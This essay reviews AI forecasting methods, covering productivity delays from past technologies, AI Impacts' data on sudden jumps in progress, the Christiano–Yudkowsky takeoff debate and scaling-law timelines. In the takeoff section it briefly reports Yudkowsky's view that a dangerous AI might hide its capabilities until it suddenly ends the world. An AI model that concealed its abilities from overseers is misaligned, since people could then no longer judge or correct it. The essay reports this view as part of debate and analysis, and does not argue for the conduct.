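Steam took longer to spread and to raise productivity. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines, and steam replaced other sources of power slowly over the next two centuries, according to the newsletter Roots of Progress (2024). The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised productivity only after 1830, according to an IMF article (2025). Until then, the industries that used it were too small a part of the economy to make much difference.

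The length of the delay depends on where the count starts.

| Technology | Starting point | Productivity gains | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | After 1830 | About 120 years |
| Steam | James Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830 | About 60 years |
| Electricity | Generation of electric current, 1830s | 1920s | Nearly 100 years |
| Electricity | Edison's power station, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
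| Computing | Microprocessor, 1971 | From 1996 | 25 years |
| Computing | IBM's personal computer, 1981 | From 1996 | 15 years |

The San Francisco Fed (2026) uses the figure of nearly 100 years for electricity to argue that transformations take time. Aghion and Bunel use a delay of thirty years and count from the 1990s, when machine learning began to replace hand-written rules, so in 2024 they expected gains from AI within a few years. Counting the same delay from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would have put the gains in the early 2050s. With only three technologies to compare and no rule for when each one began, we can't use this history to predict even which generation will see AI's effects.

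### Spending that statistics miss

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer another explanation for late gains, which they call the productivity J-curve. When firms adopt a general-purpose technology, they spend a lot on retraining people and reorganizing work. National statistics mostly don't count the results as investment.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make goods worth 100 a year, and ten of them then spend a year redesigning the business. The firm makes goods worth only 90 that year, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten workers produced something valuable. If the redesigned firm makes goods worth 115 the year after, measured productivity rises by 28%. Part of that rise is the return on an investment that the statistics left out. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

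"The Productivity J-Curve", by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, estimates that American total factor productivity (TFP) would have been 15.9% above the official figure by the end of 2017 if unmeasured investment connected with computer hardware and software were counted.

If they are right, weak productivity figures in the early years are weak evidence about how useful AI is, because we would expect them both if firms are building something valuable and if AI isn't much use. Comparing productivity growth between heavy users of AI and everyone else is more informative. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that industries with more AI adoption have had faster productivity growth in recent years, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. The paper doesn't claim that AI caused the faster growth, and industries that were already doing well may have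 adopted more AI.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the best-known argument from this class of technologies. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they consider transformative. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if AI methods improve very quickly.

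They separate the invention of a method, such as large language models, from the development of products that use it. Then individuals and firms have to decide to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits have to adapt. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, matches each stage with a way to measure it and with the things that slow it down:

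| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Developing products | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

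Progress at one stage can therefore be very fast without much happening at the next.

Some of Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence comes from older kinds of AI. They had compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, for example whether they will commit another crime. Most of these still relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Kapoor and Narayanan give safety as a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will fail. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

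For most other work, they compare AI with David's factories. A chatbot may reach everyone on the day of its release, but people still have to change their routines, and firms have to learn by trial and error how to reorganise. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't causing the delay. The cause may be a regulation, for example. In law, both sides may use the time they save to produce more documents.

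Kapoor and Narayanan also write that there is "no useful reference class" for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They can still use electricity as a guide to adoption, since expecting adoption to be slow doesn't require knowing how often something happened in the past. But they doubt the catastrophe estimates because nothing in the past is similar enough, and that might be true of adoption too.

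### The case for faster adoption

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most detailed reply. The group, which includes Daniel Kokotajlo, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years.

Its members argue that Kapoor and Narayanan looked at the most cautious users, but that the boldest ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask a chatbot right away. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They think people can fit AI into their work easily because it is general and in some ways similar to a person, so a lawyer can consult it the way they would consult a paralegal.

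The results of surveys on AI use vary a lot with the question asked. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A majority of doctors used AI for some purpose, but that included transcribing their notes.

AI Futures Project also argues that a few adopters matter far more than the rest, especially AI companies. These companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and already use their latest models. If AI speeds up their research enough, they could develop systems that get around the obstacles that slow everyone else down. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the obstacles lie outside the AI systems, so better technical design won't remove them. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve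 itself.

### How fast people have taken up AI

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, but its lead is much smaller in workplace use. The table measures adoption from each technology's first mass-market product and combines figures from the Harvard Gazette (2024), the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* and The Decoder.

| | Generative AI | Internet | Personal computer |
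|---|---|---|---|
| Early use, for any purpose | Nearly 40% after 2 years | 20% after 2 years | 20% after 3 years |
| Time to reach about 40% | 2 years | About 5 years | About 12 years |
| Early use at work | 28% after 2 years | – | 25% after 3 years |

Fortune (2024) reported that Narayanan called the survey behind these figures a "hype case study" because it would count someone who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in the past month. Personal computers were also expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. Kapoor and Narayanan think generative AI may have spread more slowly than the computer did when measured by hours of use.

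They relied on an early estimate that people used generative AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In the journal version of the study, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) raised the range to between 1% and 7%. The newest figures, from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and the data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, run to the second quarter of 2026:

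| American workers | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours in which it helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The share of work hours that AI helps with has grown by about 28% a year. At that rate, it would reach half by about 2035. If it instead rose by the same number of percentage points each year, it would reach half in about 2061. New technologies often spread faster and faster before slowing down, and less than two years of data is too little to tell which stage AI is at. The survey also relies on people's reports of their own use, so it probably misses much of what AI agents do unsupervised.

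Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that by the end of 2025 about 18% of American firms had adopted AI, according to the Census Bureau, while about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work. The two surveys used different questions and a large employer counts as one firm, so the gap is hard to interpret. It may mean that workers are bypassing their employers, as AI Futures Project argues, that the reorganisation David described has barely begun, or both.

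Adoption also differs between rich countries that can buy the same products, so access to the technology can't explain much of the difference. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs, compared with 36.3% in Britain and 25.6% in Italy, according to the St. Louis Fed.

### One formula, two answers

Assumptions about adoption are part of the reason why Daron Acemoglu's forecast of productivity growth is so much lower than Aghion and Bunel's. Both forecasts use the same formula for the gain in TFP over ten years:

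TFP gain = share of tasks AI could affect × share of those where using it pays × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the value produced

The MIT Stone Center lists both sets of inputs:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect, by share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those where using it pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% |
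| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Extra growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

No single input explains the difference. Aghion and Bunel's figures are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times Acemoglu's, and these multiply to about ten.

Each pair of inputs reflects a choice about which evidence is relevant. Researchers who judged tasks one by one found that AI could affect about 20% of them, while a study that looked at the abilities jobs require put the share at 60%. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, the analysis of images by software, which found that AI was worth its cost at the time for that share of vision tasks. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% within ten years. For the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged two experiments. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers became 56%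 more productive, though Acemoglu thought its task was too narrow to be relevant. With the lowest value for every input, Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year, and with the highest they get 1.24.

The adoption survey provides a rough check. Acemoglu's first two inputs imply that firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for 4.6% of tasks within ten years, but workers were already using it in 6.3% of their hours by mid-2026. They say it saves them 2.2% of their time. If they turned all of that into extra output, TFP would rise by about 1.2%, nearly twice Acemoglu's total for the decade. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT came out, that is a little under 0.4 points a year, about halfway between the two forecasts. Workers may overestimate the time they save, or spend it on something other than work, but Acemoglu's figure for adoption still looks too low.

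Aghion and Bunel also forecast directly from history, without the formula. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, annual growth will rise by 1.3 percentage points, the difference between 1.8% and 3.1%. If it matches the effect of computing in the United States, the increase will be 0.8 points. Even the smaller increase would more than double France's underlying productivity growth, which they estimate at 0.5% a year.

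These forecasts credit the new technology with the entire change in growth. But Europe in the 1920s was also recovering from the First World War, and Aghion and Bunel don't remove that recovery by leaving out the years 1914 to 1920. The forecasts also depend on which country's history they use. Europeans bought computers too, but their productivity growth slowed after the mid-1990s, so a forecast for France based on computing in Europe would have predicted no boost.

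### A warmer planet or a much warmer one

Whether forecasters compare AI to computing or to the industrial revolution can affect forecasts well outside economics. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a standard model of how the economy and the climate affect each other. They ran the model once with AI resembling computing and once with AI resembling an industrial revolution. The results below are for 2100 and assume that governments do little to cut emissions.

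| | No AI | AI like computing | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person | 1.8% a year | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions per year, billion tonnes of CO₂ | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming from AI | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Damage from one more tonne of CO₂ | $492 | $376 | $4,107 |

As the last row shows, AI that resembles computing makes each extra tonne of carbon less harmful than it would be without AI, because its help in adapting to a warmer climate outweighs the effect of its extra emissions. AI that resembles an industrial revolution makes each tonne about eight times as harmful. Climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the computing case and a quarter in the industrial revolution case. With the best possible carbon tax, they would cancel less than 4% in either case.

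Ye and colleagues treat their two cases as lower and upper bounds, but the upper bound is much lower than the explosive growth that some economists consider possible. It is also unclear why an industrial revolution should mean growth of 4.1%. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since they industrialised, so the similarity must be that growth roughly doubles. Benjamin Jones's objection to extrapolating such ratios applies here too.

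### What steam engines never did

Steam engines, motors and computers needed people to run them, work out what to use them for and invent better ones. The long delays depended on how quickly people did that work. If AI can do some of it, for example by redesigning a firm's procedures or writing the software that connects its departments, past delays may be a poor guide. The Lucas critique also applies here, because AI would be changing the process that produced the historical pattern.

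Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) similarly argue in *The Agentic Economy* that economists have treated technology as something that raises productivity, whereas AI agents can also prepare decisions, coordinate work and carry out tasks. They describe this transition as under way, but their data don't measure how much work people have fully handed over to agents.

Aghion and Bunel forecast only the temporary boost to growth from using AI to produce goods and services. They leave out research, and so any lasting increase in the rate of new ideas, which is why they say their formula may give a lower bound. They also say it could be too high, because a few large companies control most of the data and computing power and could keep new competitors out.

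AI differs from earlier technologies partly in degree. Newcomen's engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied coal for engines, and engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades. Neither feedback loop kept growth accelerating, because people still did most of the work. Some models describe what might happen if AI replaced nearly all labour, which no earlier general-purpose technology has done.

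The history is most useful for forecasting how AI will affect existing organisations where people decide how to use it, such as hospitals, banks and government offices. Like old factories that switched to electricity, they have established ways of working to rebuild. A firm founded this year can organise itself around AI from the start, much as a new factory in the 1920s could be built without a central drive shaft. AI companies have even less to rebuild, and their research could change how capable everyone else's AI is.

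## How often technologies improve suddenly

If the best AI systems improve a little at a time, governments and rival companies can react to each new one, but they may have no time to react if one company's next system is far better than anything before it. Forecasters can estimate how likely such a jump is by looking at how often other technologies have improved suddenly.

The main collection of cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. It covers 37 or 38 trends (the post announcing the results gives both numbers), including ship sizes, bridge spans, the power of explosives and the strength of chess programs. AI Impacts calls a sudden advance a discontinuity and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate.

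### How a jump becomes a number of years

According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of sudden jumps, partly by offering a reward for examples and partly by searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers kept the ones that seemed promising and had usable data. They left out measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because jumps in those are too easy to find.

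For each new record in a trend, they then took four steps:

1. They chose the stretch of earlier history that best showed the current trend, and decided whether it looked more like a straight line or an exponential curve.
2. They calculated the average rate of progress between the first and last points of that stretch.
3. They worked out how many years the new record would have taken at that rate.
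4. They subtracted the years that had actually passed since the previous record.

Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, catching up doesn't count. If the measure doesn't improve for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the discontinuity is zero.

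AI Impacts reports discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and calls those of at least a hundred years large. It counts a discontinuity as robust if a researcher also judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to stand well outside it.

### Superconductors and penicillin

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* finds that the record rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year from 1911 to 1986, when a new ceramic reached 35 K. Physicists had believed that the limit was about 30 K. In 1987 a related material reached 93 K. At the old rate, that 58 K gain would have taken 141 years instead of one, so the discontinuity was equal to 140 years of progress.

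The record then kept rising, by an average of 5.7 K a year from 1986 onwards, according to the study. At that rate, 58 K is only about ten years of progress, so the jump looks more like the start of a faster trend. Grace (2020) reports that fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. World economic growth may have changed in this way around the industrial revolution, and AI training results sped up in 2026. Grace warns that the link between rate changes and discontinuities was a quick observation. It may also come partly from the method, since the first points of a faster trend will look like jumps when measured against the slower one.

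Penicillin is famous but produced no discontinuity in this dataset. Doctors first gave it to a patient in 1941, and American companies were mass-producing it by 1944. In *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends*, AI Impacts looked for the drug's effect on syphilis deaths in the United States. The largest break from the trend was worth five years of progress, but it came around 1940, before penicillin was widely available. Even in June 1942, there was only enough American penicillin to treat ten people. The largest change in reported cases came in 1944 and was worth four years of progress, though the earlier trend covers only three years.

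Penicillin cured about 85% of the patients who completed treatment, while the older treatment with arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90%. But the older treatment took about a year and had toxic side effects, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full course. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone finished. Multiplying the cure rates by the completion rates suggests that the share of all patients cured rose from roughly 23% to 85%. This calculation is rough, and the two cure rates may not be quite comparable, but it shows that a measure can leave out most of an invention's effect. AI Impacts still doubts that penicillin was a large discontinuity on any measure, because an arsenic drug introduced in 1910 had already been a huge improvement on mercury.

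### The ten large jumps

Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
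| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

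Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain discontinuities. Five of these events, including the building of the Eiffel Tower, produced robust discontinuities equal to less than a century of progress at the previous rate. The other 48 broke from trends that were too short, noisy or irregular for the break to be surprising.

Grace estimates that an average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust discontinuity in any given year. These jumps were big enough to account for about 14% of all progress in an average trend. The first estimate implies about a 1% chance that some measure of AI will jump by a century's worth of progress in the next ten years. People who worry about sudden AI usually want to know instead whether AI will pass a particular level, such as human ability at some task, as part of a large jump. The second estimate puts that chance at about 14%.

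Neither figure is a real base rate, because the researchers chose trends that they suspected of jumping. AI Impacts says its figures can serve only as a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. The researchers may also have missed some jumps because they examined some trends only over short periods, which would make the figures too low. The yearly rate falls to about 0.02% when AI Impacts pools all the years of all the trends, largely because some trends include thousands of years with hardly any data. Grace thinks much of the data is somewhat unreliable, but would be surprised if better data added or removed more than three of the ten events.

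Counting in years creates another problem for fast-moving fields like AI. Neither of the two AI trends among the 38 had a discontinuity of ten years. One was the strength of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the other was image recognition, where AlexNet convinced many researchers that neural networks worked. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team in an annual contest mislabelled at least 25% of the images in 2010 and 2011. In 2012, AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. That was only a few years ahead of the trend, because error rates were already falling quickly, and the trend was only two years old.

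By METR's measurements, the length of software tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, a sudden jump worth ten years of progress would take AI from one-hour tasks to tasks of more than 100,000 hours. A two-year jump at that rate would make the tasks about ten times as long, which would astonish people in the field but be too small for AI Impacts to report.

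### Jumps that mattered and jumps that didn't

A large discontinuity on one measure may make little difference to anything else. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its holds were never full and it ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Even nuclear weapons improved suddenly on only some measures. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the cost of an early atomic bomb at about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, excluding development, and the cost of a ton of TNT at about $10,400. The TNT figure covers only the explosive, not the rest of a bomb, so it isn't clear which was cheaper, but there was no sudden gain in explosive power per dollar.

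AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress should be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements there and can usually find many small ones. The wider dataset fits this idea. Sixteen of the trends measured a feature of a product that wasn't its main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Six of those 22 measured roughly what a product is for, and they had two discontinuities between them, neither large. That is a small sample, but it suggests that AI's usefulness should jump less often than its score on any one test.

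Some jumps happened because a technology had to pass a threshold before it could do the task being measured. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. But planes couldn't fly that far until 1919. By then, after sixteen years of steady improvement, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record jumped.

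### Costs that fall by a fixed share

Costs have usually changed much more smoothly. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls by a fixed share each time the total number ever made doubles. As an equation, this is

cost = cost of the first unit × (total output so far)^(−*b*)

where *b* shows how quickly the cost falls. If it falls by 20% with each doubling, *b* is 0.32. When the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth costs $64, and the thousandth costs about $11.

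Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this rule on 62 technologies. They predicted later costs using only data up to some past date, then compared the predictions with the actual costs. Of the six rules they tried, Wright's did best. A general form of Moore's Law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, was close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because output also tends to grow exponentially. If total output doubles every three years, for example, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is the same as a fall of about 7% a year.

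In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) modeled the costs of 53 technologies as falling at a steady average yearly rate, with random shocks. From this they calculated how wrong a forecast was likely to be after a given number of years, and the actual errors matched their calculation well. Cost curves are therefore a better forecasting tool than AI Impacts' dataset, because they have a tested margin of error.

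Cost curves begin only once people are making something. No cost curve for atomic bombs existed before 1945, and nobody could have used a smooth fall in the price of flying to predict when the first plane would fly. The two samples are also biased in opposite directions, since AI Impacts collected suspected jumps, while long price series exist only for products that people kept making. A cost curve may predict what today's AI abilities will cost in three years, but it can't predict when a new ability will appear.

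### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth progress

Paul Christiano expects AI's effects to grow smoothly, and Eliezer Yudkowsky does not. Christiano set out his view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and the two later debated it at length online (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano predicts that world output will double within some four-year period, growing an average of 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

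Christiano expects AI to speed up progress gradually, mainly because before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already be very valuable. Suppose human researchers contribute 100 units of progress a year, and AI contributes 1 unit at first but doubles its contribution every year. Annual progress rises by 1% in the first year, 14% in the fifth and 39% in the seventh, when AI overtakes the researchers. By then people have seen progress speeding up for years. If the first useful AI instead contributed 200 units a year from the start, annual progress would triple immediately. How suddenly progress speeds up therefore depends heavily on how good AI is when it first becomes useful, and Christiano expects companies to start using it while it is still rather weak.

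Smooth progress could still be very fast. Christiano imagines AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that.

Yudkowsky denies that a slightly worse version of a technology must have nearly as much effect. He says that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His favourite example is human evolution. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have got nowhere near it. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve abilities that hadn't been selected for. AI companies are trying to make useful systems, so they should find such changes early, while the gains are still small. Yudkowsky answers that small changes to a brain did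 produce general intelligence, so such changes exist and AI developers could find one.

Christiano's reply works best for abilities that developers measure and train for. But language models first learn by predicting text, and some of their abilities were unplanned by-products, a little like what happened in evolution.

Yudkowsky also compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear reactor. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others, and the multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to about 0.00005 of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. A 0.2% difference in the multiplication factor therefore changes the result nearly 500-million-fold. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this comparison is about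 a single reactor going from almost inert to extremely active, not about the jump in explosive power in 1945.

The arithmetic is right, but it is less clear that AI research has such a threshold. A reaction below the threshold dies out because neutrons escape or get absorbed, while an improvement to an AI system remains even if the next one takes longer to find. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* makes this objection, and adds that AI already helps people with research. Human researchers keep progress going while AI's share of the work grows, so progress doesn't have to speed up suddenly when AI could continue the research without them.

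They also disagree about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Yudkowsky sees it as a break in the trend. Christiano thinks it mainly shows what happens when a large laboratory enters a field previously left to individual programmers, and he expects fewer such leaps once companies invest trillions in AI. In another discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky a few days later, Christiano pointed to the steady progress of chess programs, and AI Impacts' data support him on this.

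### Smooth on which measure?

Yudkowsky's broadest charge is that people can always find, in hindsight, something that changed smoothly. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates the point with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results only in a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the growth rate is the same.

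Something similar happened with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its score for predicting text roughly continued an existing trend, but it could do things that earlier models couldn't, and nobody had been able to predict what score a model would need to do them. Yudkowsky calls it a "shell game" to point to the smooth trend in scores and then tell people to expect abilities to change smoothly too.

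Whether a technology seems to have jumped depends partly on the trend and the measure used. In AI Impacts' data, the size of the ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been following a steeper curve, which pointed to infinitely large ships within a couple of decades. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Anyone looking for a jump can also usually find an odd measure that has one.

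Answering the charge would require choosing a measure, and how large a change would count as a jump, before knowing the result. People would also have to care about the measure, or about something it has a known connection to. Christiano offers to do this for AI companies' revenue, the number of jobs AI does and any current benchmark, and invites Yudkowsky to name a different measure if he prefers. For example, Christiano predicted that income from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually.

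Yudkowsky was reluctant to bet on income. He said that if he ever bet on a sudden jump, he would pick a lightly regulated industry, but he doubted that economic measures would give much warning. He expects regulation to keep AI out of much of the economy, and thinks a dangerous AI might hide what it can do. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend until AI suddenly ends the world. He could be right, but years of smooth growth would then hardly be evidence against his view. Christiano replied that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't claim that events so far have proved him right.

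Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually bet on whether AI would win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky thought an AI win was only a little more likely than Christiano did. AI could also win through steady improvement, so the bet is a poor test of whether progress comes in jumps.

A better test might come from framing the disagreement as *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* does, as a question of whether early human-level AI will get most of its gains from existing systems that keep improving or from new kinds of systems that improve faster. Forecasters can watch for the second possibility by plotting the progress of each kind of system separately, including kinds that are still worse than the best. Christiano already forecasts this way, by estimating when one trend will cross another. Grace thinks this method would have worked for intercontinental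 missiles. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and an unpowered missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so anyone following both trends could have seen the jump coming. That forecast needed only simple physics to convert a rocket's speed into its range, but nobody has a comparable formula for estimating from an AI system's test scores how much it could speed up AI research.

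## What machine-learning evidence predicts and what it leaves out

Forecasters who use machine-learning evidence measure AI directly, and they get new figures every few months. But the records are short, and several of the best-known trends have already changed pace.

### From computing power to a date

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind fitted a formula, which researchers call a scaling law, to the losses of several hundred models:

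loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the network, *D* is the number of tokens it learns from, and *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model. *A* and *B* are constants. Doubling *N* shrinks the *N* term by 21%, and doubling *D* shrinks the *D* term by 18%. A developer can fit the formula to cheap models and forecast the loss of an expensive one before paying to train it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool partly for this reason.

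To get a date from the formula, a forecaster has to decide how low the loss must go. In 2023 the research group Epoch AI did this in five steps:

1. It chose a target, which was AI that could write scientific papers a human judge couldn't tell from an expert's. It thought such AI would probably change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. It converted the target into a loss. The further a model's loss is above *E*, the more clues each token gives the judge. If the gap is 0.01, a perfect judge needs about 100 tokens to reach odds of roughly 3 to 1 that a machine wrote them. Epoch AI's median guess was that people need 53 times as much text. That makes 5,300 tokens, about the length of a paper.
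3. It used the scaling law to calculate how much computation a model needs to reach that loss.
4. It projected how much computation would be available each year, by multiplying the money spent on a training run, the computation a dollar buys and the efficiency of the algorithms.
5. It looked for the year in which the available computation passes the requirement.

The median was 2029, with a 10% chance of 2084 or later. Epoch AI said that the forecast showed what the trends implied and that its authors' views might differ. An internal poll supplied several of the least certain inputs, including the factor of 53. The forecast also limited spending to a share of gross world product, which was assumed to grow by about 1.9% a year, so even this method relied on a forecast of economic growth.

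Algorithmic efficiency is especially hard to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which imply that the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress. They trained small models using the methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 44, whereas halving every eight months would have cut it by a factor of 512 over the same six years.

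Both results may be right. Patel and Han think newer designs mattered mainly by making very large training runs possible, an effect that can't be seen in small models. If they are right, efficiency depends on spending, and a forecaster who projects the two separately misses the connection.

### Comparisons with the brain

Other forecasters start from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do these tasks. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system that could do what a brain does. Her lowest comparison was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10^24 operations. Her highest was all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41. Estimates for neural networks of roughly the brain's size fell between the two.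 Cotra weighted these estimates, projected how spending and the price of computing would change, and got a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. That date depended heavily on the weights, because the lowest and highest comparisons were seventeen powers of ten apart.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses the brain to argue against relying on trends in what AI can do. He thinks such trends are a good guide to tasks that AI already does passably, but a poor guide to tasks it can't do yet. In 2013, for example, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote in an influential economics paper that computers could do only what programmers could reduce to explicit rules. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, didn't mention answering questions, programming, mathematics or making images.

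Erdil instead asks what resources a task requires. A brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 30, which gives about 10^24 operations. AI companies passed that amount of computation in training in about 2023, and for most tasks they have at least as much data as a person sees. He argues that the missing resource is therefore a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

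Evolution found that algorithm using at most 10^45 operations, while AI companies had probably used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. Erdil assumes that companies are equally likely to find it at each power of ten in between. If their total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers, which gives them a 16% to 20% chance of finding it. He halves this in case the model is wrong, but then says the real chance should be well above 10% because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

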